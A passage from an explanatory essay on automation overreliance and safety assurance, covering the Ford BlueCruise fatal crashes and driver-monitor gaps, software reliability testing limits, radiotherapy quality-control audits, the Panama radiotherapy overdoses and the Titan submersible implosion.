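BlueCruise, Ford's driver-assistance system, steers and controls speed on approved motorways while the driver takes both hands off the wheel. The driver still has to watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026) covers two crashes in early 2024 in which Ford Mustang Mach-E cars using the system hit stationary vehicles at night. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered away.

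In San Antonio, Texas, the Ford was travelling at about 75 mph when it hit a Honda stopped in the centre lane, killing the Honda's driver. The Ford's driver was probably looking at the navigation screen. In the last five seconds before the crash, he glanced at the road three times, for no more than 0.4 seconds in total.

A camera-based monitor tracked the driver's eyes and recorded him as attentive, with medium to high confidence. It sounded an alert only after a driver had looked away from the road for five continuous seconds, and a glance back of 0.2 seconds reset the timer. Someone could therefore look away for 4.8 seconds, glance up for 0.2 seconds and keep repeating this, watching the road only 4% of the time. At 75 mph, the car travels about 160 metres between those glances.

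The driver in Philadelphia was doing about 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone when she hit two stationary cars, killing their drivers. The NTSB attributed the crash to her impairment from alcohol, possibly worsened by cannabis, and to distraction, probably by a phone. The monitor could not distinguish watching the road from watching a phone held in the same line of sight, and Ford did not design it to detect impairment.

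Above 65 mph, the cruise control ignored any stationary vehicle that its sensors had not detected moving, because Ford feared that it would mistake signs and bridges for cars and brake suddenly in traffic. Ford's reason was sound, since needless braking can also cause crashes, but the owner's manual did not tell drivers about this limit. A separate emergency braking system could respond to stationary vehicles at any speed, but Ford did not expect it to detect them with enough confidence to brake in conditions like these.

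The NTSB found that both drivers had relied too heavily on the automation. Contributing factors included the car's inability to detect the Honda in San Antonio and, in Philadelphia, Ford's failure to integrate its speed-limiting system properly with BlueCruise. Skores, in *NTSB says 'automation overreliance' contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*, quotes a Ford spokesperson as saying that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". Both can be true if "defect" means a part that failed to meet its specification. Dekker and Woods rejected that defence for MCAS, and it is no stronger here, because the specification allowed a driver to watch the road only 4% of the time. WardsAuto reported that the defects office of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator, had opened its own investigation.

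Even drivers who noticed the hazards had little room to avoid them. In San Antonio, the car ahead of the Ford swerved out of the lane just in time. In Philadelphia, the driver ahead avoided the stopped cars but lost control and hit the barriers.

### Which remedies work

*Training with real failures.* Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained 24 people to run a simulated process plant with a diagnostic aid. Those who had seen the aid give wrong diagnoses during training later checked its advice more thoroughly, but they were still at risk of following bad advice. The *Royal Majesty*'s second officer had received three weeks of on-the-job training, which probably gave him very little experience of malfunctions. The company could have disconnected the GPS antenna on a clear day in open water and let each officer discover the failure himself. Such exercises work best for faults the trainers have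 thought of.

*Periodic manual control.* In a 1996 experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, people supervised an automated engine monitor and detected few of its failures during the first 40 minutes. Some then did the monitoring themselves for ten minutes. When the automation resumed, they detected more of its failures than people who had supervised it throughout. Kessel and Wickens also found that practice at controlling a system made people better at monitoring it. A ship's officer could plot one position each watch from radar and landmarks, which would also provide an independent check on the GPS. Ephrath and Curry's results are a reason to schedule manual periods for quiet times.

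*Attention monitoring.* The NTSB wants Ford's monitor to add up short distractions over a longer period and to distinguish the road from objects in front of it. Counting the total time drivers look at the road would close the 0.2-second loophole. A stricter monitor will also interrupt more drivers who are checking a mirror or a junction, and if most alerts seem pointless, drivers will treat them like any other false alarm. Cameras are also limited because people can look at a road without thinking about it. The engineer Missy Cummings told the Associated Press, in a report carried by WTOP, that people who take their hands off the wheel will probably take their minds off driving too.

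*Showing the evidence behind a report.* The label "DR" was accurate, but "Position estimated, no satellite signal for 28 hours" on the main console would have been much harder to overlook. Still, displaying evidence does not ensure that anyone uses it, since Skitka's students had correct gauges in front of them. In a second experiment by Kerstholt and Passenier, which Gawron also describes, 30 students got the same advice from either a fully automatic system or one that made them enter the relevant values themselves. Students took more incorrect actions with the fully automatic system. Jovchevski and colleagues also favour tools that make it slightly harder for an operator to accept a recommendation. This is practical for checking a ship's position or a medical diagnosis, but not when a driver has only three seconds to act.

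These experiments support using the remedies to make people more likely to notice a failure, but no remedy makes noticing reliable enough to be the only protection. Where software can compare two independent sources, it should do so continuously. The *Royal Majesty*'s autopilot could have compared GPS with Loran-C every few seconds and alerted the officers to any discrepancy, so that they would only have had to investigate it.

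### Blaming the operator

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that operators often take the blame for failures they had little control over. Elish compares them to a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver in a crash. By absorbing the blame, the operator protects the technology's reputation and the people who designed and managed it.

Elish's main example is Three Mile Island. Within two weeks of the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* ran the headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". An Associated Press article later opened with the same point and mentioned the poor design of control rooms only at the end. Elish accepts that the operators' actions made the accident worse, but she objects to separating those actions from the misleading instruments, neglected maintenance and the managers who had let known problems continue.

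She applies the idea to a self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 with a safety driver at the wheel. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Investigators had found that the driver was looking at her phone for much of the journey. She therefore had some control over what happened, but Uber had given her a long, uneventful monitoring task of a kind that people do badly.

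The case for holding operators responsible starts with what they could control. The Philadelphia driver did not need to understand BlueCruise's sensors to know that she should not drive after drinking, or at 27 mph above the limit. Pennsylvania charged her with homicide while driving under the influence, and WTOP reported in March 2026 that the case was still pending. A driver who expects the manufacturer to take all the blame also has less reason to watch the road. Jovchevski and colleagues consider it plausible that following a system without consulting readily accessible evidence is negligent. They see strong automation bias as a failure to exercise judgement when the operator has a duty to do so.

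Negligence is a fair charge only if the evidence was accessible and a competent person would normally have used it. The Lion Air crew could not have looked up MCAS in their manual, because it had no entry on it. On the *Royal Majesty*, three watch officers and the master all failed to notice "DR" on the display, which suggests that other officers would probably have missed it too. The display, the training and the company's procedures explain that failure better than any individual's carelessness.

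A poor display helps explain why the second officer believed the ship was on track, but it does not excuse his false report about the buoy. He knew he had not seen it, the master had asked him directly, and telling the truth would have taken a few seconds. A truthful answer should also have prompted the master to check the Loran-C.

Blaming an operator does not reduce anyone else's responsibility. Although the Philadelphia driver chose to speed, Ford decided to let drivers set the cruise control up to 20 mph above the posted limit, even with the speed-limiting system on. Punishing her may deter other drunk drivers, but it will not change how high drivers can set the cruise control.

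## Judging before use whether the system and its checks are good enough

Before people start to depend on a system, an *assessor* has to decide whether it is safe enough. The assessor may work for a regulator, the customer or a firm hired to give an outside opinion. The developer usually presents a target failure rate and a *safety case*, a written argument, with evidence, that the system meets the target.

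The claim in a safety case for the petrol tank might be that the tank will overflow less than once in 500 years. The argument could be the earlier calculation, which combined the failure rates of the gauge and the switch, with the switch tested yearly, to get one overflow in about 570 years. The evidence would be repair records for the gauge and test records for the switch.

The assessor's main job is to find the assumptions behind such a figure and see how it changes if they are false. If the yearly test reveals only 80% of the switch's faults, the tank will overflow about once in 120 years. If the same sludge can jam both floats, it will overflow even more often.

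### What an integrity level means

IEC 61508, the general industrial standard for electronic safety equipment, sorts targets into four *safety integrity levels* (SILs), much like the railway levels used on the Cambrian Coast line.

| Level | Works continuously: one dangerous failure in | Works on demand: fails once in |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 100,000 to 1 million hours | 10 to 100 demands |
| SIL 2 | 1 million to 10 million hours | 100 to 1,000 demands |
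| SIL 3 | 10 million to 100 million hours | 1,000 to 10,000 demands |
| SIL 4 | 100 million to 1 billion hours | 10,000 to 100,000 demands |

If the yearly test finds every fault, the tank's switch fails about once in 114 demands, which puts it in SIL 2 based on failure probability alone. If the test finds 80% of faults, the switch fails about once in 24 demands, which puts it in SIL 1.

Engineers can calculate such figures for hardware from records of how often components break. Software fails because somebody made a mistake, not because it wears out, so for software the standard recommends development and testing methods that become stricter with each level. "SIL 4 software" therefore usually means that the developers followed the SIL 4 methods, not that anyone measured its failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, called it "astonishing"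 that engineers who use the standard still did not agree on what failure rate they could claim from following those methods. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard highly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4, but also recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate very high reliability.

### Three billion hours

If a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below λ, a tester needs a failure-free run long enough that a system failing at exactly λ would have only a 5% chance of completing it. This means e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λT is about 3 and the run must last about 3/λ hours.

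| Claim, with 95% confidence | Failure-free hours needed | Time on one machine |
|---|---|---|
| Under one failure in 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 3.4 years |
| Under one in a million hours | 3 million | 340 years |
| Under one in a billion hours | 3 billion | 340,000 years |

A thousand machines would still need 340 years to test the last claim. If one machine failed, the testers would need a total of about 4.7 billion hours. If they then repaired the software, they would be testing a different program.

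Extrapolating from the faults already removed does not shorten testing enough to make it practical. Butler and Finelli showed this in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), using data from six experimental programs. In one, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to under 0.08% after the sixth. They assumed that this trend would continue until the program had at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing in a ten-hour flight. Finding the last fault that had to be removed would alone take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

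Butler and Finelli show with an example that assuming several versions of a program fail independently does not solve the problem either. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two versions fail together once in 10 million hours. A hundred years of testing would probably reveal no joint failure. An engineer who then assumed independence would estimate the system's failure rate at about 3 in 10 billion hours, roughly 300 times too low.

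Butler and Finelli's test times depend heavily on how often the software has to process an input. A flight control computer handles ten or more inputs a second. If a program needed only one input a day and a tester could run each in a tenth of a second, the average testing time before a failure would fall from over a million years to 16 months for the same reliability target.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked instead what an assessor should believe after a perfect test. If she starts with no other evidence and the system runs for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for a further t hours is

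t₀ / (t₀ + t)

An evaluator who has seen a system run for 1,000 hours without failure can be 99% sure that it will run for the next ten, but the chance that it will last another 1,000 is only 50%, and the chance that it will last another million is 0.1%. To have an even chance of a billion more hours without failure, she needs to have seen a billion already. She can start with a stronger belief that the system is reliable, but if she concludes after a 1,000-hour test that it will probably last a million hours, nearly all of her confidence must have come from something other than the test.

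They also show why successive repairs bring smaller gains. The faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so later repairs tend to remove faults that cause fewer failures. During tests of a command and control system, the estimated average time to the next failure rose 3.6-fold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the total test time rose almost 12-fold.

This does not make the target unreasonable. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that even if a critical system fails only once in a billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one-in-ten chance of such a failure over 30 years. Existing systems may meet the target, but assessors cannot establish this by testing them before use.

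### Other grounds for confidence

Developers can reply that they prevent faults instead of counting failures, and civil aviation largely works this way. DO-178, its guidance on airborne software, sets no numerical limit for software errors because no method of estimating them was judged reliable enough. Instead, it describes disciplined development and documentation. Littlewood and Strigini objected that regulators were demanding a very low failure rate and then accepting insufficient evidence because nobody could prove that the rate had been met. They later acknowledged that some people considered this a caricature.

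The reply is stronger if good development counts as evidence that the software has no dangerous faults. Suppose an assessor is 99% sure of that, and thinks a faulty version would fail once in 1,000 demands. She can then put the chance of failure at 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000 demands, without a long test. But she needs a reason for the 99%. If a method has succeeded on all n earlier projects, and she knows nothing else about it, the formula that Littlewood and Strigini use puts the chance of success on the next project at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes give 92%, and reaching 99% requires 98 successes. The formula also assumes that the new project resembles the old ones and that somebody established that the old products were good enough.

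Formal proof avoids the sampling problem because it can cover every possible input. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler argue that life-critical computers require such mathematical methods, and that engineers must design the systems to be simple enough for the methods to work. Even if the specification is correct, the proof can contain mistakes, and the real machine may not behave like its mathematical description. Proof tools have improved since the 1990s, but in their 2011 review Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. Without those figures, an assessor cannot say how much confidence a proof justifies.

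Service history comes from real use, so it avoids doubts about whether a test was realistic. If 1,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year for ten years without a dangerous software failure, their 30 million hours support a claim of less than one failure in 10 million hours. The aviation target is 100 times stricter. The history must also cover the same software in the same use, and someone must have recorded the failures. The code that Ariane 5 inherited from Ariane 4 did not meet the first of these conditions. A good record can also end abruptly. The Bell telephone switches in the United States reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage on 15 January 1990.

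Cheap computing has weakened the original argument somewhat. A thousand computers, each simulating the system at 100 times its real speed, could complete 3 billion hours in under three and a half years. The assessor then has to ask whether the simulated inputs resemble real ones and whether the program that marks each answer right or wrong is correct. Littlewood and Strigini accept that simulation has moved the limits, and think the limits now depend on such doubts.

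Several kinds of evidence together justify more confidence than any one of them, though according to Littlewood and Strigini not dramatically more. Littlewood and Strigini also defend assigning probabilities to design faults, which some engineers consider a waste of effort and an invitation to self-deception. They argue that anyone who prefers one set of practices to another is already claiming that it will lead to fewer accidents. That seems right, and an honest statement of 70% confidence is more useful to a regulator than a safety integrity level (SIL) whose meaning is disputed.

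The most practical response is to require less reliability from the software. British nuclear guidance in the early 1990s did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. Testers can support that figure by running about 30,000 realistic demands without a failure. Any further reliability has to come from separate protection, so the quality of the checks matters as much as the quality of the system.

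### Measuring the checks in a radiotherapy clinic

Clinics make many mistakes in planning and delivering radiotherapy and catch most of them before treatment, so they can measure how well their checks work. Ford, Terezakis and colleagues (2012), in *Quality control quantification (QCQ)*, used the incident logs of two academic clinics from 2007 to 2010. Staff had reported 4,407 incidents, none of which harmed a patient. The researchers worked out which of 15 common checks could have detected each of the 292 incidents that could have been most serious and 30 minor ones.

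The best single check, a physicist's review of the treatment plan, could have detected 63%. Every other check could have detected less than 50%. A combination of seven checks could have detected 97%, and adding more did not help. The combination included reviews by a physicist and a physician, a pause by the therapists before treatment, weekly checks of the patient's chart and measurements of the radiation leaving the patient's body. One widely used check, a trial delivery of the plan before treatment, added little.

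These percentages are probably too high. A check that could have detected an error may miss it when staff are busy. The logs were also voluntary and contained only errors that somebody had noticed, so an error that escaped all 15 checks would normally not appear in them.

A clinic can better estimate how many errors a check misses by doing the check twice. *A method for empirically validating FMEA RPN scores* describes a clinic where physicists looked for the same problems before treatment and again in the first week, and recorded which check found each one. Suppose the first check finds 40 errors and the second finds ten more. If each check finds the same fraction p of the errors present at the time, then 10/40 = 1 − p, so p is 75%. There were therefore about 53 errors at the start, and about three remain. If some errors are harder to see than others, this estimate of the remaining errors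 is too low, because both checks miss the hard ones.

In *Assessing initial plan check efficacy using TG 275 failure modes* (Riegel, Polvorosa and colleagues, 2022), ten physicists took a list of 46 high-risk failures from a professional body's report and identified which steps in their own clinic would catch each one. They marked for follow-up any failures that no step would catch, and a committee reviewed 1,599 local incidents for comparison. An assessor can ask for such a list even where no incident has occurred.

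### Hospitals' own tests against an outside phantom

In intensity-modulated radiotherapy (IMRT), the machine builds up the dose from many small, shaped beams. Before treating a patient, hospitals commonly deliver the plan to a detector and compare the reading with the calculated dose. An outside body in Houston, now called IROC, can run a separate test. It sends hospitals a *phantom*, a plastic head and neck with detectors inside. The staff scan it, plan a treatment and irradiate it as they would a patient, then return it to IROC, which reads the dose.

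*Institutional Patient-specific IMRT QA Does Not Predict Unacceptable Plan Delivery* (Kry and colleagues, 2014) compared the two tests for 855 irradiations between 2003 and 2013. The hospitals' own tests had flagged between 2% and 18% of the irradiations that failed the phantom test, depending on how the researchers interpreted the results. The figure varied from 3% to 54% between types of test. No pass mark caught most of the bad plans without rejecting many good ones.

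A later study, Kry's *Independent recalculation outperforms traditional measurement-based IMRT QA methods in detecting unacceptable plans*, tested a different check, in which IROC recalculated the dose from each hospital's plan using its own model of the treatment machine. Of the 337 cases, 18 failed the phantom test. The hospitals' measurements had flagged one of those 18 (6%), and the recalculation flagged 13 (72%). With so few failures, the exact percentages are uncertain, but the difference is too large to dismiss. An assessor should ask what share of the bad plans a check catches rather than how often it is right, because a check that passed every plan would have been right 95% of the time in this sample.

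Recalculation cannot entirely replace measurement, because it does not involve the treatment machine and would miss a fault in it. Sun Nuclear's *Addressing Misconceptions on IMRT QA* (2021) disputes parts of Kry's position, though the company's business is radiotherapy quality assurance, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. The document also agrees with him on some points, including that good measurements can detect several kinds of error.

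### What recent audits found

Hospitals' own checks still miss errors in radiotherapy that outside audits find. *Comprehensive end‐to‐end dosimetry audit for stereotactic body radiotherapy* (Shaw, Alves and colleagues, 2025) reports on 782 plans delivered to a chest phantom on 159 machines in Australia and New Zealand between 2018 and 2024. Stereotactic treatment gives large doses in a few sessions, so a misplaced beam does more damage. Every plan had passed the hospital's own check, but the audit found 60 out of tolerance. About 4% of soft-tissue plans failed, as did about 10% of spine and lung plans.

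In 22 of the 60, staff had wrongly matched the images they use to position the patient. Hospitals' plan checks typically leave out this step, so putting more plans through the same check would not have revealed the problem. Redelivering the plan with correctly matched images fixed it every time. The audit cannot show what share of bad plans the hospitals' checks catch, because plans that a hospital rejected never reached the auditors.

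Results were worse for proton therapy, which uses a beam of protons instead of X-rays. Duan, Mehrens and colleagues (2026), in *Trends and Challenges*, analysed 402 IROC phantom irradiations by 57 institutions from 2009 to 2024. Only 76% passed, and 38 of the institutions failed at least once. The pass rate was 97% for the brain phantom but 63% for the lung phantom and 57% for the liver phantom, which can both move to imitate breathing. The overall pass rate did not improve significantly in 15 years.

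Improvement is possible, at least for easier cases. *Quality Assurance for Clinical Trials* reports that the pass rate for IMRT head-and-neck phantoms rose from about 69% in 2001 to 91% a decade later. Pass rates also depend on the pass mark. In the same data, 82% of irradiations over the whole period passed with an allowed dose error of 7%, but only 69% would have passed with 5%. A failure does not mean that patients were harmed, because the auditors' limits leave some margin.

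The phantoms need testing too. In *IROC phantoms accurately detect MLC delivery errors*, Edward, Pollard‐Larkin and colleagues (2025) deliberately shifted the beam-shaping metal leaves by up to 2 millimetres and examined the effect on the dose.

### Panama: a missing hand calculation

At the National Oncology Institute in Panama City, a computer program calculated how long to expose each patient to the beam from a cobalt source. Staff shielded healthy tissue with metal blocks, but the program accepted no more than four. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Investigation of an Accidental Exposure of Radiotherapy Patients in Panama* (2001) reports that in August 2000 staff wanted to use a fifth, and found that they could enter several blocks as if they were one. The program accepted this without a warning. When staff traced the blocks' outlines in a particular way, the program calculated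 treatment times about twice as long as they should have been.

The staff adopted the new method without calculating a treatment time by hand or measuring the dose in a tank of water. Some patients had unusually severe side effects, but nobody found the cause until March 2001. By then 28 patients had received overdoses. Eight had died by the time the agency's experts visited, and the experts judged that radiation had probably caused five of the deaths.

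A rough hand calculation can reveal an error of a factor of two. Suppose the source delivers 1 gray (100 rads) a minute at the depth of the tumour, and the doctor wants 0.5 gray from each direction. The beam should be on for about half a minute each time. If the computer gives a full minute, a hand calculation that ignores the blocks and is 10% out will still show that something is badly wrong. The calculation takes a few minutes and does not use the program's method of handling blocks.

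The hospital needed a rule that staff check the program by some other means whenever they start using it differently. It could have made this rule without suspecting this particular fault.

### Questions for an assessor

- *What does the target leave out?* The usual aviation figure of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours originally excluded software faults. A target may also cover only part of a system, or assume that operators respond promptly.
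- *Which assumption would do the most damage if it were false?* The developer should be able to name it and produce the evidence for it. For the petrol tank, it might be that the yearly test finds every fault.
- *Does the evidence concern this version in this use?* On the Cambrian Coast line, the assessor closed a serious objection after accepting comments on the wider French signalling system.
- *What does the check not cover?* The Australian and New Zealand hospitals needed a check on positioning, and another review of the dose would not have supplied it.
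- *Who paid for the check, and who chose the samples?* A developer can pay for an honest check, but the assessor should know whether the checker would lose work by reporting a fault, and whether the developer could withhold the result. Outside auditors have interests too. Kry and several of Shaw's co-authors work for the bodies that run the phantom audits, and their findings support the case for such audits.
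- *Has the check ever found a fault?* If it has passed 500 plans and rejected none, the plans may all have been good or the check may be unable to detect a bad one. The assessor can find out by slipping in a few plans with known errors, without telling the people who do the checking, and making sure that nobody uses those plans on a patient.

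## Acting on early warnings and learning from accidents

An assessor approves a system on evidence gathered before anyone depends on it. Daily use produces more evidence, some of it hard to interpret, such as a strange noise, a reading that jumps or a patient who says the treatment burned. Suppose the petrol tank's gauge freezes for 20 minutes one night and then starts moving again. Nothing overflows, and the next delivery goes normally. The company could blame a sticky float and carry on, or it could do the following.

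1. Stop using the system, or limit it to uses that would be safe even if the worst explanation were true. The company could fill the tank only halfway and have somebody read the tape every hour.
2. Copy the data before anyone restarts, resets or repairs anything. On the Cambrian Coast line, staff overwrote the logs that might have confirmed the cause.
3. Write down what the operator saw, heard and did, and keep it as evidence even if it contradicts the instruments. When technicians cannot reproduce a fault, the operator may be the only person who knows what set it off.
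4. List the possible explanations and look for something on which they differ. If the float stuck, the computer's log will show a steady signal. If a cable worked loose, the log will probably show gaps.
5. Tell everyone else who uses the same equipment, including what nobody knows yet. Hospitals kept using the Therac-25 partly because its manufacturer had not told them about earlier overdoses.
6. Resume normal use only after someone has confirmed the cause, ideally by making the fault come and go at will. If nobody can, keep the restriction, or add a protection that works whatever the cause is.

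Getting the gauge to move again, as people did repeatedly at Buncefield, does not confirm anything.

When people cannot stop using a system they distrust, they can often restrict how they use it. A person with diabetes who begins to distrust her glucose sensor still needs to know her glucose level. If the sensor reads falsely low, she may eat sugar or skip insulin that she needs, and her true level may climb dangerously. A finger-prick test provides an independent check because it uses a drop of blood and a separate meter. She can keep wearing the sensor but do a finger-prick test before acting on a reading that does not match how she feels. If she learns that her batch of sensors may be faulty, she should also test on a schedule, because a false reading can look plausible.

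### What a false alarm costs

Most unexplained events turn out to be harmless, so a company that stops for all of them will usually stop unnecessarily. Stopping is still worthwhile if the chance of disaster, multiplied by the harm, exceeds the cost of stopping. Suppose a submersible makes a loud bang, cancelling the rest of the season would cost $2 million, and the company values the loss of the vessel and five people at $60 million. It should cancel if the chance that the bang means fatal damage is above 2/60, or one in 30. At that threshold, 29 of every 30 cancellations would be unnecessary.

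A cheap test makes it worthwhile to act on a smaller chance of danger. If the company can send the vessel down empty for $100,000 and learn reliably whether the hull is sound, the test is worth doing whenever the chance that the hull is unsound is above one in 600. Companies that prepare such tests in advance will find it much easier to act on weak warnings.

The calculation assumes that the same party bears the financial loss from stopping and the danger from continuing, which is rarely true. The company loses the income from a cancelled season, while the passengers face most of the danger. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169* (2026) points out that the savings from carrying on are easy to count, but the loss of safety is not. It is better to write the rule for stopping before a season's income is at stake.

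### Titan's eightieth dive

The Canadian report concerns *Titan*, a submersible in which the American company OceanGate took paying passengers to the wreck of the *Titanic*, 3,840 metres down. On 18 June 2023 it imploded during a descent, killing all five people on board. Its hull was a carbon-fibre cylinder nearly 13 centimetres thick, made of five layers glued together, with a titanium dome at each end. According to the NTSB's *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025), OceanGate's staff considered ultrasonic inspection of the hull impractical, and an outer shell and a rubbery coating hid its surface. The staff relied on sensors instead.

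Carbon fibres make a noise when they break, and eight acoustic sensors inside the hull picked up these noises. A former director of engineering said that the pilot's display turned yellow after 30 loud noises, or "hits", and red after 50, at which point the pilot was supposed to abort. The count restarted with each dive and excluded noises at the surface. Sixteen strain gauges also measured how much the hull deformed under pressure, mainly so that staff could study the readings afterwards.

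Some of these sensors had probably failed. The NTSB found that three of the eight acoustic sensors had registered nothing on any of the 2022 dives it examined. A failed sensor showed no data, and nobody could reach most of the sensors without dismantling the vessel. By the time of the accident, seven of the 16 strain gauges were not working properly.

OceanGate had once responded to a warning much as the procedure recommends. On several dives in 2019, people inside *Titan* heard its first carbon-fibre hull cracking, and an employee then found a crack. The company stopped diving and had specialists inspect the hull. It later tested the hull in a pressure tank, found more cracks and never dived with it again. OceanGate dismissed the director of engineering, who had insisted on this response, shortly after he refused to approve the summer 2019 expedition.

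On 15 July 2022, as *Titan* came up from the wreck on its 80th dive, the people inside its second hull heard a loud bang, and so did the crew of a small boat on the surface. Staff told passengers that the hull had shifted in its metal frame. Stockton Rush, the chief executive, looked at the sensor data and told the director of engineering, "Let's dive again and see what happens." *Titan* made three more deep dives in the next eight days, two of them to the wreck.

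### What the readings showed

An undamaged hull deforms in proportion to the pressure, so a graph of strain against depth should be a straight line. If two of the glued layers have separated, they can move independently at low pressure. Deeper down, the water presses them together and they behave almost like one piece again, so the graph will bend at shallow depths and look normal below.

OceanGate plotted strain against time, with depth alongside. The shape of that curve depends on how fast the vessel descends, so dives are hard to compare. After the accident, the NTSB plotted the same data against depth and saw the line bend near the surface on every dive after the bang. The Canadian investigators measured the bend at one gauge on top of the cylinder by comparing the slope in the first 300 metres with the slope for the whole dive.

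| Date | Dive | Depth | What the data showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2021 | 70 | 3,840 m | Slope near the surface 21% steeper than for the whole dive |
| 15 July 2022 | 80 | 3,840 m | Burst of noise and a sudden jump in some strain readings |
| 19 July 2022 | 81 | 3,840 m | Slope near the surface 98% steeper |
| 22 July 2022 | 82 | 3,840 m | No apparent change from dive 81 |
| 23 July 2022 | 83 | 2,954 m | No apparent further change |
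| May and June 2023 | 84–87 | 10 m or less | No data available |
| 18 June 2023 | 88 | Imploded at about 3,360 m | Data destroyed |

The two agencies interpret this differently. The NTSB describes the readings as linear until dive 80 and concludes that layers probably separated at the end of that dive. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada found a smaller bend in the readings from almost a year before the bang, and says that nobody can determine whether the bang caused the larger one, because OceanGate did not inspect the hull thoroughly afterwards. The disagreement hardly matters for the decision in July 2022, because the readings from dive 81 were a reason to stop whether the damage was sudden or had been growing for a year.

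Those readings could also have settled whether the bang came from the hull shifting in its frame. Such a shift may well make a bang, and perhaps a jump in the readings at that moment, but it is much less likely to change how the carbon fibre responds to pressure four days later. Diving again to see what happened would have been a reasonable test if OceanGate had sent *Titan* down empty and decided beforehand which result would mean damage. The readings from the next dive did indicate damage, but the company did not recognise it.

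It also had three successful dives, but these are weaker evidence of safety than they seem. If the bang had left a one-in-ten chance of implosion on every later dive, the vessel would still have had a 73% chance (0.9³) of surviving three.

OceanGate then left *Titan* in an open car park in Newfoundland for part of the winter, where any water in the hull could have frozen and forced the layers further apart. In 2023 it towed the vessel about 2,900 nautical miles across open sea on a floating platform, instead of carrying it on a ship's deck as before. The NTSB thinks the hull suffered more damage after dive 82 but could not establish how. According to the Canadian analysis, the damage more likely built up with each dive. In its calculations, the cylinder could have used up more than 82% of its life before the last dive if the hull material matched the weakest sample tested, but should have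 survived if it matched the strongest.

OceanGate had a written rule that three "strikes" were enough to cancel a dive. Strikes included worse weather than forecast and delays of over an hour. A score above 48 on the day's risk assessment also counted as one strike, and on the morning of the last dive the score was 35.

### What the American investigators concluded

The NTSB attributed the implosion mainly to OceanGate's engineering process, which had never established how strong or durable the hull was. OceanGate's flawed analysis of the sensor data contributed, because a correct analysis would have led the company to take *Titan* out of service after dive 80. Weak regulations and voluntary guidance were also factors.

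The US Coast Guard had published its report two months earlier. According to The Jerusalem Post, it called the monitoring system severely defective and found that Rush had set all the alert thresholds himself, that there was no audible alarm, and that the vessel had never had an independent safety review. The Maritime Executive's article *NTSB* reports that the Coast Guard also found glaring differences between OceanGate's written safety rules and its practice, and that both agencies thought the company could have caught the flaws itself.

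The same person set the thresholds, ran the company, piloted the vessel and decided whether it would dive again. Even a better graph could have prevented the dive only if somebody with the authority to cancel it had acted on the graph.

### Could the sensors have warned the crew in time?

OceanGate expected the acoustic system to give the pilot enough warning to surface. When a contractor asked how well the hull would withstand repeated dives, the company replied that the system would detect damage in real time.

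There is some evidence for this idea. Engineers have used acoustic monitoring on other composite structures. According to the NTSB, OceanGate stopped a tank test of a one-third-scale model in August 2020, at a pressure equivalent to 2,500 metres, because the monitoring data showed that it was about to fail. The Canadian report says that both models built that year failed, at 3,000 and 3,300 metres, so this one may have been tested again. But an engineer can release the pressure in a test tank at once, while a pilot has to ascend to reduce it, which takes time.

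*Titan* took about two and a half hours to rise from the wreck, or roughly 26 metres a minute. The crew would not have needed all that time, since the load on the hull falls as the vessel rises. Climbing 384 metres takes 15 minutes and reduces the load by 10%. If that reduction was enough, a warning 15 minutes before the collapse might have saved them. In 15 seconds, they would have risen only about six metres.

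The hull probably failed by buckling, in which a structure that has been carrying its load becomes unstable and folds. Damage can accumulate for months beforehand, but the fold is almost instantaneous and can happen without a steady increase in breaking fibres. In a December 2015 test, one of the carbon-fibre domes on an early model gave way at about 3,000 metres, and the strain gauges gave no warning. OceanGate told its stakeholders that the dome had probably buckled.

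The alert thresholds were also doubtful. OceanGate had based them on the first hull and on scale models, none of which had separately cured layers glued together. It never tested a hull of the final design to destruction, so it could not know what sounds such a hull would make before failing. On the dives after the bang, the sensors picked up some noises, but never enough to trigger an alert.

Nobody knows what the pilot saw on the last dive. A message that *Titan* had dropped two weights reached the support ship less than eight seconds before the sound of the implosion. The NTSB calls dropping weights at that depth a standard way to slow the descent. According to the Canadian investigators, OceanGate's procedure was to drop them much closer to the seabed, which was still some 500 metres below. The pilot may have been reacting to an alert or just slowing down early. The acoustic data would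 probably show which, but the only copy was on board. *Titan* was already sending its position to the ship about every eight seconds, and it could probably have sent the number of acoustic hits too.

To show that such a system works, a company would have to destroy hulls of the same design and record how much warning each one gave. If all ten hulls in a test gave enough warning, the company could be 95% confident only that at least 74% of such hulls would do so (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). To have the same confidence about 99% of hulls, it would need about 300 successes in a row. Building the hull from a material that engineers understand better would probably cost less than destroying that many.

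The sensors were more useful between dives. The strain readings showed a visible sign of damage 11 months before the implosion, which left ample time to retire the submersible. They could not reveal anything that happened after dive 83, because *Titan* went no deeper than 10 metres in 2023 until the day it was lost. A dive to 600 metres that spring with no one aboard would have covered the depths at which the readings had changed, at less than a sixth of the pressure at the wreck.

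### Silence on the surface

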